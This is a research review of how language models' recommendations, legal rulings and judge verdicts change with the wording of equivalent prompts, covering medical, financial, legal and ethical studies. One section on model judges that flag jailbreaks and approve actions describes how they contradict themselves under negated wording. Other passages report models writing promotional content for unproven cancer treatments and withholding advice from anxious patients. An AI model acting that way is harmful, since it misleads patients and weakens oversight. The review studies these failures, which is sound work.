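Zhang and colleagues used 240 scenarios, 60 each from health care, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one, a person was considering putting $8,000 of their savings into a friend's startup. In another, a person was considering signing a settlement in a workplace dispute. The researchers presented each scenario with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success, and gave the models each version in a separate conversation. Two reviewers checked that the two wordings in every pair described the same decision.

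### From "uncertain" to "no"

The recommendation changed category in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons and reversed directly in 0.63%.

| Change from gain frame to loss frame | Comparisons | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain to no | 1,301 | 60% |
| Yes to uncertain | 681 | 32% |
| No to uncertain, or uncertain to yes | 129 | 6% |
| Between yes and no, in either direction | 42 | 2% |

At least 92% of the changes made the advice less favorable in the loss frame, whereas random variation would have moved answers in both directions.

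Direct reversals are rare, but this is only partly reassuring. A patient who hears "uncertain" may go back to the doctor with questions, while one who hears "no" may give up a treatment the doctor recommended.

These changes far exceed the noise floor of 7%. Zhang and colleagues measured that floor in a follow-up, where they ran three of the models three times on each version of 32 scenarios rewritten in a conversational style. The style made little difference. Matched runs changed category in 34.2% of cases with the conversational wording and 36.8% with the original templates, and the average shift in the risk rating was the same. When the prompt stated both probabilities, most of the changes disappeared.

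Readers could notice the difference too. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model or frame had produced them. They scored the risk conveyed by the answers at 3.24 in the gain frame and 3.51 in the loss frame, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also found the loss-frame answers more directive.

### Low chances of success

The frame had the largest effect on the models' risk ratings when success was unlikely.

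| Chance of success | Increase in risk rating, loss frame | Increase in confidence rating, loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.11 | −0.14 |

One possible reason is the size of the number in the prompt. When the chance of success is 20%, the gain frame contains "20%" and the loss frame contains "80%". When it is 80%, the numbers are swapped. The models were more confident in whichever version contained "80%", although the difference was much larger when that number referred to failure. Negative wording and large numbers may therefore both have an effect, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate them.

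The pattern matters in medicine whatever its cause, because some of the hardest medical decisions are about treatments that usually fail. But Zhang and colleagues do not report results by domain, so their results don't show whether the pattern or the overall rate of 32.4% holds for medical advice specifically.

### Seven models

| Model | Category change | Direct reversal | Increase in risk rating, loss frame |
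|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini was by far the most sensitive model, and without it the average rate of category change falls from 32% to 27%. The newer GPT-4.1-mini changed category less than half as often as GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-5, which is newer still and more capable, changed category slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini and also reversed its advice more often.

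Which model the frame affects more depends on the measure. The frame shifted GPT-5's risk ratings less than GPT-4.1-mini's, but a small shift can change a model's answer if it was already close to the line between "uncertain" and "no", while a larger shift can leave the answer unchanged if the model was further away. A patient would notice a change of category, but such changes depend on how close the model was to the line as well as on how strongly the wording affects it.

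The ranking also changed in the follow-up with conversational prompts. GPT-4o-mini was still the most sensitive, at 56.5%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to 32.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 14.1%, which reversed their order. The follow-up used different wording and fewer scenarios, and either could have caused the change. Differences of about 10 points between models in the main test are therefore a poor guide to which one to trust.

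These results can't show whether size helps, because they don't include a large and a small model from the same generation of one family. Newer, stronger models weren't always more consistent. Reasoning didn't reliably make models consistent either, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, each changed category in about a third of comparisons.

### GPT-4 and the lung-cancer choice

The closest comparison with doctors uses the choice from the 1982 lung-cancer study. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten biases known from medical decisions. They told the models to answer as clinicians. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that Wang and Redelmeier created 500 clinician characters with different specialties, experience and locations.

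GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of answers when the case used survival figures and in 12% when it used mortality figures. The framing gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among the physicians in the original study. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect on this case.

The comparison with physicians is limited because one model played all 500 characters, and their specialty, experience and other traits made no significant difference to its biases. The case is also famous, and asking a model to play a doctor may encourage it to imitate how doctors are known to answer, much as naming the disease experiment seemed to do in Bose's study.

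Like the accountants, GPT-4 had the relevant skill, in this case arithmetic, but was still sensitive to the frame. In another of the ten tests, it had to calculate the chance that a patient with a positive screening result was really ill, which depends on how common the disease is. Clinicians do badly at this task, but Petrova reports that GPT-4 was right more than 90% of the time, whether the disease was common or rare.

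A general warning about bias did little to reduce it. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) asked an OpenAI model to keep cognitive biases and other reasoning errors in mind. Its answers became 50% longer and mentioned biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%.

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published the same lung-cancer test on models from 2025 or 2026. For newer models, a rough comparison with doctors is possible from the changes that Zhang and colleagues counted. The share of "yes" answers fell by 681 comparisons as models moved to "uncertain". Up to 129 moves from "uncertain" to "yes" may have offset this, and the 42 direct reversals could have gone either way. The framing gap for "yes" is therefore between these limits:

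(681 − 129 − 42) / 6,644 = 7.7 points

(681 + 42) / 6,644 = 10.9 points

The same calculation for "no" gives an increase of 17 to 20 points in the loss frame. The benchmark for doctors is 15 to 35 points, probably nearer the lower end. The newer models were therefore somewhat less sensitive to framing than doctors if we count recommendations to go ahead, and about as sensitive if we count recommendations against.

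Neither count makes the two groups fully comparable. Three quarters of the models' scenarios had nothing to do with medicine, and the models could answer "uncertain", whereas the physicians in the lung-cancer study had to choose a treatment. Many of the doctors' cases also mentioned death, while the models read about a "positive outcome" that might not happen. The figures are not good evidence that these models are much worse than doctors, but they don't support the idea that a model's advice is independent of wording either.

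### Leading questions

Patients often ask whether a treatment works instead of quoting a probability. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in positive and negative forms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then classified each answer by whether it described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment.

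When Yun and colleagues asked the same positive question twice, the recorded conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time. When they asked one positive and one negative question, agreement fell to 72.0%. Repeating a question therefore produced about 24% disagreement, and changing the question added only about 4 points. Those 4 points may not all come from the frame, because the researchers did not repeat the negative questions to check whether their answers vary more on their own. Some of the 24% may also come from errors by the model that recorded the conclusions, which was right about two thirds of the time on a harder test of reading medical evidence.

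The effect is much smaller than the 27 points beyond noise found in the tests of restated probabilities. A likely reason is that the models only had to report what the given evidence showed, whereas in those tests they had to recommend an action.

Not all of these pairs were equivalent. "Does it work?" and "Does it not work?" ask about the same fact, but a treatment can be less than completely safe without being "dangerous", and a friend's report that it worked is different information from a report that it failed. In four-message conversations, which included such reports, agreement was 78.4% for repeated positive conversations and 70.7% for opposite ones. The gap generally grew as the conversation went on, except with GPT-5.1. A friend's experience shouldn't change a model's account of what the trials found, but such a change is closer to giving in to persuasion than to a framing effect.

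Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, compared prompts that were further from strictly equivalent. They tested 14 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 alternative therapies. The imaginary users in the prompts either accepted the medical evidence or contradicted it, by promoting an unproven therapy or doubting a proven one. Unsafe responses rose from 5.1% to 14.4% when the user contradicted the evidence.

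These users hold different beliefs, and a good adviser should correct only one of them, so different answers are not a sign of inconsistency. The answers should be judged on whether they are safe, and much of the safety problem came from models complying with a particular request. The last message in each conversation asked for promotional content saying the treatment was effective or ineffective, and the model wrote such content in 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure. The result is important for patients, but it provides little evidence about whether models would give different advice if the same probability were restated.

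Unsafe responses fell from 14.7% when the models received each message separately to 5.2% when they received all five in one conversation. Conversation had the opposite effect in the trial-evidence study. Here, having its earlier warnings in the conversation may have made it easier for a model to repeat them, or to point out that it had never recommended the treatment.

### A patient's voice and fears

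Doctors usually describe a case in the third person, while patients describe their own. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference affects models' advice, using the cases of 67 real patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. Treatment can prevent a rupture but carries its own risks. The models, using extended reasoning where available, read each case as told by a clinician, by the patient in neutral terms, by the patient afraid of treatment, and by the patient afraid of going without it.

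The table shows how many of the 67 patients each model advised to have treatment, based on the most common answer in five runs. Parentheses show the number of cases in which the model did not commit to a recommendation.

| Model | Clinician's account | Patient, neutral | Patient, afraid of treatment | Patient, afraid of no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32 (0) | 21 (4) | 24 (1) | 20 (6) |
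| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 (0) | 24 (4) | 15 (13) | 19 (7) |
| GPT-5.4 | 29 (0) | 29 (0) | 29 (1) | 32 (0) |

When a clinician's account was replaced with a patient's neutral account of the same facts, Gemini stopped recommending treatment in seven cases and started recommending it in none, which is hard to explain as random variation. This brought its advice closer to that of the hospital's specialists, who had recommended treatment for only 18 patients.

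GPT-5.4's total stayed at 29 because its advice changed for four patients in each direction, which could be random variation. But the type of treatment it recommended changed more systematically, which a comparison of only "treat" and "don't treat" would have missed. Among patients it advised to have treatment both times, it switched seven from surgical clipping to coiling, a less invasive procedure done through the blood vessels, and none from coiling to clipping.

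Adding a patient's fear also differs from restating a probability, because fear is new information. When patients said they were afraid of treatment, Claude stopped recommending it in ten cases and gave a noncommittal answer instead. Narayan and colleagues call this algorithmic risk aversion and argue that it leaves anxious patients without guidance when they most need it. But when a decision is this close, a patient's strong reluctance is a good reason to discuss the options further before recommending an operation.

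They also found that fear more often moved recommendations away from the specialists' choice (18 cases) than toward it (10). If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that fear makes the advice worse.

### Typos and colorful language

The style of a patient's message can also affect a model's advice about whether to seek care. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patient messages in nine ways, including adding typos, extra spaces, hesitant phrases and dramatic language. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, four models, including GPT-4, became 7% to 9% more likely to suggest that patients look after themselves at home, and colorful language had the largest effect.

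A typo should not affect whether a model advises a patient to stay at home. Hesitant language is less clear-cut, because a patient who says they "possibly" have chest pain has given slightly different information from one who says they have it. The test therefore mixes changes that should make no difference with some that might reasonably matter.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared four models with 36 medical students on similar changes. They concluded that changes in style and gender affected the models more than the humans. They measured this with mutual information, which is how much the answer to one version of a case reveals about the answer to the other.

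This measure puts the models at a disadvantage, because they almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests or other resources. Suppose a model recommends home care for 2% of patients and never changes its answer. Its mutual information is about 0.14 bits, because its answers barely vary between patients. People who recommend home care for half the patients and change a fifth of their answers score about 0.28 bits, twice as high, despite being less consistent. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models were more sensitive to style.

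By a simpler count of changed answers, the models were more consistent than the students when the format of a case changed. GPT-4 turned written cases into conversations between an imaginary doctor and patient, and then into summaries. The students' recommendations on home care and resources changed about 20% more than the models' did, and the summaries made students much more likely to recommend home care. Some of the change in the students' answers reflects disagreement between people, because no student read two versions of the same case. The summaries may also have left out symptoms that the students would have acted on.

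## Does a model's ruling change when the same facts are told differently?

Models often change a ruling when a retelling favors the other side. But an emotional plea has almost no effect when a clear rule decides the case. Nobody seems to have tried both kinds of retelling on the same cases, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the rule.

### Supreme Court cases retold

*Framing Matters* introduces FRAGILE, a benchmark of about 24,000 cases with two options each. In 6,725 of them, the model rules for one side in a real US Supreme Court case. The others are moral dilemmas, emergencies in which the model decides whom to treat first, and conflicts between duties to work, family and friends.

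The researchers recorded which option a model chose, then used other language models to retell the case in favor of the option it had rejected, in one of three ways. Value-laden narration rewrites the scenario around a value that supports the rejected option, such as safety or free expression, without naming the value. A time slice describes the rejected option by its immediate effects and the chosen one by its long-term effects. Vividness rewrites the rejected option as a scene of action and leaves the other option unchanged, so "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

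As a control, the researchers also paraphrased each case without favoring either option. The table shows how often three small models reversed their rulings in the Supreme Court cases, with the rate for paraphrases in parentheses. Each ruling is the majority answer from ten runs.

| Retelling | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 39.9% (18.5%) | 41.5% (25.0%) | 49.2% (19.5%) |
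| Time slice | 23.6% (21.0%) | 23.1% (18.2%) | 27.2% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 8.5% (15.2%) | 8.3% (8.8%) | 9.6% (7.8%) |

On average, value-laden narration reversed rulings about 23 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, and the time slice about 5 points more often. Vividness had no effect beyond that of paraphrasing. The effects ranked in the same order in two commercial models. Value-laden narration reversed 32% of GPT-4o-mini's rulings and 37% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, while vividness reversed 1% and 3%.

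*Framing Matters* reports an average reversal rate of 28.6% across all four kinds of case. Paraphrases alone reversed about 18% of the three small models' decisions, so only about 10 percentage points of the average reflect the slant of the retellings.

Every retelling favored the option the model had rejected, so these figures show how easily a slanted account can overturn a decision. Ordinary differences between two honest accounts would probably overturn fewer. The abstract of a conference version, *FRAGILE*, also reports that the reversals consistently followed the frame's intended direction. This is not further evidence of an effect, because there were only two options and a model that changed its choice had to move to the one the retelling favored.

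### Did the facts stay the same?

A language model scored each retelling from 1 to 5 for how well it preserved the facts, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 3. A retelling could score 3 with one or two minor details changed. Three human raters scored a sample of the retellings, with averages between 4.5 and 4.8, so most were probably faithful.

Even the best retellings could change something important. In one moral dilemma, sacrificing a child would certainly prevent a disaster that might end human civilization. In the retelling, which received the highest possible score, the sacrifice is the only action that will prevent the disaster. The original doesn't rule out other ways, and this difference could legitimately affect the decision. The retelling also leaves out the harm to the child's family.

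The emergency cases have a similar problem. The time slice reversed 55% to 79% of the three small models' decisions there, compared with 13% to 42% for paraphrases. But when a model has to decide whom to treat first, describing one option by its immediate effects and the other by its distant ones may give it information about urgency. This objection applies less to the legal cases, but some of the 23 extra points may still come from altered facts.

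### A strange result for a larger model

FRAGILE compares model sizes within only one model family. Llama 3.1 reversed 28.6% of its decisions at 8 billion parameters and 86.1% at 70 billion. Taken at face value, this would be the strongest evidence that larger models are more sensitive to framing.

There are good reasons to doubt that vividness reversed 86% of the larger model's decisions. It barely affected the other models' legal rulings, and a model that guessed at random would reverse only about half of its decisions. More than half of the larger model's reversals came with only a small shift in its probabilities, and the four outcome categories in the results table add up to well over 100%. The researchers also give no paraphrase rate for this model. A mistake in measurement or reporting seems more likely than a threefold increase in sensitivity.

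Among the smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B reversed 26% of its decisions, slightly fewer than the 8-billion-parameter model from the previous release. FRAGILE therefore provides no evidence that larger models are less affected by wording, nor any reliable evidence that they are more affected.

### Hearing one side

*AFL-Law* tests newer models on 100 cases from India's Supreme Court. The researchers compared each model's verdict as a neutral judge with its verdict after they added persuasive framing for one side. In a separate test, they added a legally irrelevant cue that an expert favored one side.

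Persuasive framing changed 71% of GPT-5.4's verdicts at one level of reasoning effort and 76% at a higher one. It changed every verdict by one version of Grok 4. The expert cue had a weaker effect, changing 37% of verdicts by another version of Grok 4 and 33% of those by Llama 4.

With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 was more sensitive to framing by five cases in 100. *AFL-Law* concludes that the extra reasoning caused the increase, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. The result is better evidence that extra reasoning brought no large improvement, since the plausible range runs from about 7 points better to 17 points worse.

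Verdicts were more stable when the researchers translated the cases into Hindi, Chinese or Spanish. Translation changes every word and also leaves room for random variation, so neither new wording nor random variation is likely to explain the whole effect of framing. More reasoning made the verdicts more stable in Chinese and Spanish, but not in Hindi.

Framing that supports a verdict should not overturn it, so to get a rate of 100%, the researchers must have tried framing for the losing side in every case. That resembles giving a judge only the losing side's brief. Human judges might also change many rulings under those conditions, but in most trials they hear from both sides.

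Some kinds of status may influence models less than they influence people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models showed a smaller halo effect than people, meaning that prestige affected their other judgments less. But the models tended more strongly than people to judge victims as virtuous, and the results varied considerably between models and between runs.

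### A plea against a rule

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave six models nine short cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. They found that emotional stories had almost no effect on the models' decisions. Their abstract lists law as one of the three fields, but the closest cases to law are the grade appeals.

In one case, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672. Under the rules, the minimum was 680 and stories of hardship did not count. One version of each case included an emotional statement, and another included a polite, neutral statement of about the same length. The strongest emotional statement began, "I am pleading for your compassion in reviewing this case."

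The emotional statement lowered the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points, with a plausible range from 2.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher. Stronger pleas had no more effect than mild ones. When Chun and Elkins changed a fact that mattered under the rules, the models gave the correct new answer 84% of the time, so they were not just repeating a fixed decision.

Individual decisions were less steady than the average. They differed between matched emotional and neutral versions 759 times, 373 toward approval and 386 toward refusal. This nearly even split points to random variation. Chun and Elkins put the rate at 6.3%, apparently by dividing the changes by all 12,113 responses. Each comparison uses two responses, so the rate per comparison is about 12.5%. That fits their figures for individual models, which range from 8% to 20%. The three commercial-scale models were steadier than the three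 smaller open ones.

The test also covers only nine cases, and in three of them the rules already favored the person making the plea, so sympathy could not produce a wrong approval. The main evidence that models resist pleas therefore comes from six cases, each repeated many times.

### Are models 110 to 300 times more resistant than people?

Chun and Elkins make this claim by comparing effect sizes. They use Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions:

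h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The reported h for the models is 0.003, and the usual range for people is given as 0.3 to 0.8. The human values are therefore 100 to 267 times as large, or 110 to 300 times using the models' unrounded h.

A ratio is unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. If the true effect on the models were 2.1 points, the upper end of its plausible range, h would be about 0.042 for an approval rate near 50%, and people would be only about 7 to 19 times more sensitive. If the estimate had been exactly zero, the models would have seemed infinitely more resistant.

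The human figures are a larger problem because they come from other studies with different tasks. One of these, Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, has no rule that settles the choice. Nobody gave the nine cases to people, and a loan officer who had just read that hardship does not count might also refuse nearly every applicant with a score of 672. Slanted wording barely affected the judges who applied a structured legal test, for example. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that a direct comparison would strengthen their claim. Their data show that the models ignored these pleas, but not how much better the models did than people.

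### The rule or the retelling?

Unlike the cases in FRAGILE, these cases come with explicit rules that decide the outcome, and the emotional statement is added to the facts without changing how the prompt describes them. FRAGILE rewrites the scenario or the options and asks for a one-word choice without an explanation.

The kind of retelling seems to matter even without a rule. Vividness had no clear effect on FRAGILE's Supreme Court cases, but value-laden narration had a large effect on the same kind of case. Vividness is a milder change than a desperate plea, but other evidence also suggests that models can ignore sympathy. The legal blog Lawtee, in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, describes an experiment by the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran about a passenger hurt in a car accident. The experiment varied how sympathetic the parties were and whether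 the law was a fixed rule or a flexible standard. According to the blog, GPT-5 was correct in every case, which would mean that sympathy didn't change its answer even under the flexible standard.

Whether a rule would protect a model from value-laden or one-sided retellings is a separate question. Chun and Elkins tested whether models needed an instruction to ignore the story. Without one, the story still had no clear effect on three open models, but numerical limits still decided the cases. The test therefore shows that these models didn't need the instruction, but not whether they would have ignored the story without the numerical limits.

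Models do not seem to choose reliably just because a case has a correct answer. Some of FRAGILE's emergency cases come from training materials that specify which patient is most urgent, yet after the time slice the three small models chose correctly only about half the time. Models may need to be given the rule and apply it explicitly.

Many legal rules are also harder to apply than a minimum credit score because someone has to interpret their wording. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested models on this kind of interpretation and found that changing the format of the question could lead to very different conclusions. A rule can't keep a model's rulings consistent if the model interprets the rule differently when the question's format changes.

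A better test would take cases that a numerical rule decides, retell each one in emotional, value-laden and one-sided versions, and then repeat them all without the rule. If the rule keeps rulings stable, all three kinds of retelling should have little effect when the rule is included and more when it is removed.

### The same cases for models and judges

In *Judge AI*, the closest comparison with American judges, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the simulated war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges and law students. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, like the students and unlike the judges. They tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

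This supports the finding that models can resist emotional appeals, and here the human figures come from the same task. But it is only one case, with about eight judges per version. Making the defendant more sympathetic also isn't quite retelling the same facts, since the details that make someone sympathetic may themselves be facts.

Changing the order of the evidence is closer to a pure retelling. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. In an earlier experiment, Polish judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and lay people had rated the defendants' guilt from 1 to 10, and gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last.

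GPT-4o's ratings also clearly depended on the order. The newer GPT-5.2 showed a similar but weaker effect. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful thought or explicit reasons did not reliably remove the effect. The models read English translations, which makes the comparison with people slightly less exact, but both models read the same text. GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-4o could come from training, reasoning or size.

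### Pay, prices and inflation

The judges reacted differently to a consultant's pay cut and to a raise below inflation. This fits what economists call money illusion, the habit of judging sums by their face value instead of what they will buy. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) asked six recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, a set of classic questions about it. Each model answered each question ten times.

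In one question, Ann gets a 2% raise when there is no inflation, and Barbara gets a 5% raise when inflation is 4%. When asked who was doing better in economic terms, the models correctly chose Ann in 98% of answers, compared with 71% of people in the original study. But they chose Ann as the happier one in only 47% of answers. Choosing Barbara may be reasonable here, because people often judge a raise without accounting for inflation (money illusion), so she could be more pleased with her larger raise.

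In a better test of framing, a company agrees to sell computers in two years, when prices will probably have risen by about 20%. It can fix the price now at $1,200 or accept the market price on delivery. One description of the choice stresses real profit, which stays about the same if the company accepts the market price. A second stresses dollar amounts, which makes the fixed price look safe, and a third is neutral.

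| Description | People choosing the market price | Models choosing the market price |
|---|---|---|
| Real profit | 81% | 100% |
| Dollars | 59% | 60% |
| Neutral | 54% | 72% |

Under every description, the models chose the contract with the steadier real profit at least as often as people did. But the wording affected the models more, with a framing gap between the first two descriptions of 40 points, compared with 22 for people. Ciganovic and colleagues stress that the models mostly reasoned in real terms, which is true of their calculations but leaves out their greater sensitivity to wording.

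The 40-point gap is uncertain because two or three of the six models could account for most of it. The descriptions are also not strictly equivalent, since only the first explains that production costs will rise with prices. The researchers kept the original wording of the questions, and some answers named the 1997 study the questions came from, so the models did not always solve the problems from scratch.

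The question closest to the judges' case compares two publishers whose raises differ in dollars but are almost the same after inflation. In 60% of the models' answers, the firm with the smaller raises had worse morale, compared with 49% of people's answers. But that question is about how employees would feel, whereas the judges had to decide whether the pay was fair. Nobody seems to have published a test of language models on Rachlinski and Wistrich's cases. The bankruptcy plans would be the best case to test first, because the two versions are nearly equivalent and judges have already ruled on them.

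## Do models that check other models' work depend on how the question is put?

Large models give contradictory judgments on about 6% to 8% of items when a question changes from positive to negative wording. The rate is much higher for small models.

Developers use model judges to grade answers that have no answer key, flag harmful text, and approve or block actions that another model proposes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes using them to decide whether code is correct when tests are missing or incomplete. Developers may use the same question template for thousands of verdicts, so its wording carries no information about any one item.

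### Two questions, opposite answers

"Is this text toxic?" and "Is this text non-toxic?" ask about the same property, so a consistent judge that answers yes to one must answer no to the other. These invented answers come from a judge that tends to agree:

| Text | "Is this toxic?" | "Is this non-toxic?" | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude insult | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thank-you note | No | Yes | Yes |
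| Sarcastic joke | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harsh book review | Yes | Yes | No |

A filter that asks the first question would remove the joke and the book review, but one that asks the second would keep them. The judge contradicts itself on two of the four texts, so its inconsistency is 50%. Its lean toward yes is:

lean = (share answered yes twice − share answered no twice) / 2 = (50% − 0%) / 2 = +25 points

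Inconsistency also sets a minimum error rate. If every text is either toxic or not, exactly one verdict in each contradictory pair is wrong, so at least a quarter of this judge's verdicts are wrong.

### Fourteen judges

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, ran this test on 14 models and four tasks. The models judged whether 1,000 answers were truthful, 1,000 texts were toxic and 1,000 sentences were grammatical. The fourth task, jailbreak detection, was to judge whether 300 responses gave concrete guidance toward a prohibited goal. Every prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, a one-sentence reason and a yes-or-no answer.

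The table shows the percentage of items on which each judge contradicted itself. The average gives each task equal weight, and a positive lean means the judge tends to answer yes.

| Judge | Truth | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59 | 80 | 34 | 92 | 66.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 41 | 7 | 23 | 23.7 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 8.0 | +1.2 |
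| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 7.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67 | 54 | 50 | 20 | 47.7 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85 | 63 | 45 | 45 | 59.5 | −18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22 | 33 | 6 | 6 | 16.7 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18 | 13 | 71 | 4 | 26.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 8.2 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 7.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 7.6 | −0.6 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 7.6 | −0.9 |
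| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5.7 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 5 | 5.8 | −1.4 |

This is the most direct evidence on whether scale makes oversight more consistent, and it mostly favors larger models. In Llama 3.1, the 70-billion-parameter judge contradicted itself a third as often as the 8-billion one. Qwen2.5's contradiction rate fell from 48% at 1.5 billion parameters to 7% at 72 billion, although the 3-billion model did worse than the smallest. The 14-billion model also did worse than the 7-billion one, entirely because of its 71% contradiction rate on toxicity.

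Added size helped less among the largest models. More than doubling Qwen's size from 32 to 72 billion parameters reduced the framing effect by about one point, and GPT-5 did no better on average than GPT-5-mini. The newer Llama 3.3 matched Llama 3.1 at the same size. o4-mini, which was trained to reason, did not visibly differ from GPT-4o, but the prompt also had GPT-4o write a short reason before answering, so this is a weak test of reasoning training.

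Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts and found a noise floor of 0.8%, compared with 5.7% across wordings. They did not measure the noise floor for the other 13 judges. They also did not test a neutral paraphrase, such as "Would you call this text toxic?", so part of the remaining five-point difference might come from rewording of any kind.

GPT-5 contradicted itself on 32 of the 300 jailbreak responses, about as often as the older GPT-4o, so at least 5% of its verdicts on that task were wrong. One response described a video game that glorified violence against civilians. GPT-5 answered yes when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, citing its specific design elements. It also answered yes when asked whether the response avoided such guidance, on the grounds that the description was too general.

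### Judges that lean toward yes or no

All four Llama judges leaned toward yes, and all four OpenAI judges leaned toward no. Some judges' contradictions were clearly one-sided. About four in five of Llama 3.3's were a double yes, and about four in five of GPT-5's were a double no. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself most often, but its double yes and double no answers were almost equally common, so its lean was close to zero.

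The wording of a template affects which mistakes a judge model makes. A judge that tends to answer no will often miss toxic texts when asked whether a text is toxic, and flag harmless ones when asked whether it is non-toxic. A developer who tests only one wording could mistake the judge's preference for no for leniency or strictness.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that the direction of the bias depends on the model, with some models leaning strongly toward yes and others strongly toward no. It cites a 2025 study by Braun of nearly 38,000 question variations about legal texts, in which models tended to answer no in English. This resembles the tendency of chatbots to favor "no" in moral dilemmas.

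Examples in the prompt can shift a judge model's verdicts more than negative wording does. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge read sample verdicts before grading answers to questions about videos. When at most half of the samples were yes, its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate. When most were yes, it accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on another, 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human rates. Only one set of samples was mostly yes, so something else about those examples may have contributed. Unlike a negated question, samples can also legitimately show a judge what standard to apply.

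Giving a judge model direct access to the evidence may not make it independent of its prompt. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected the same database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also read a false verdict from an earlier check, and it marked the transfer as failed. The false verdict added information rather than just changing the wording, but the judge had already seen that the transfer worked.

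### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested negation in ethical decisions instead of grading. They gave 23 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with a proposed decision. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The proposal took four forms:

- They should rob the store.
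- They should not rob the store.
- They should save their daughter even if it means robbing the store.
- They should not save their daughter if it means robbing the store.

To compare the answers, Elkins and Chun recorded each one as supporting or opposing the robbery. Agreeing with a "should" sentence counts as support, and so does disagreeing with a "should not" sentence. They call this logical polarity normalization. A model's score on a dilemma is its highest rate of support across the four forms minus its lowest, so 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal.

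The average score was 0.79 for the small open models, 0.41 for American commercial models and 0.39 for Chinese ones. Newer models weren't always steadier. GPT-5.2 scored 0.41, worse than GPT-5.1's 0.20. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44. Gemini 3 Flash scored a perfect 0.00, although 12% of its responses were unusable. Reasoning lowered Grok 4.1's score from 0.48 to 0.23.

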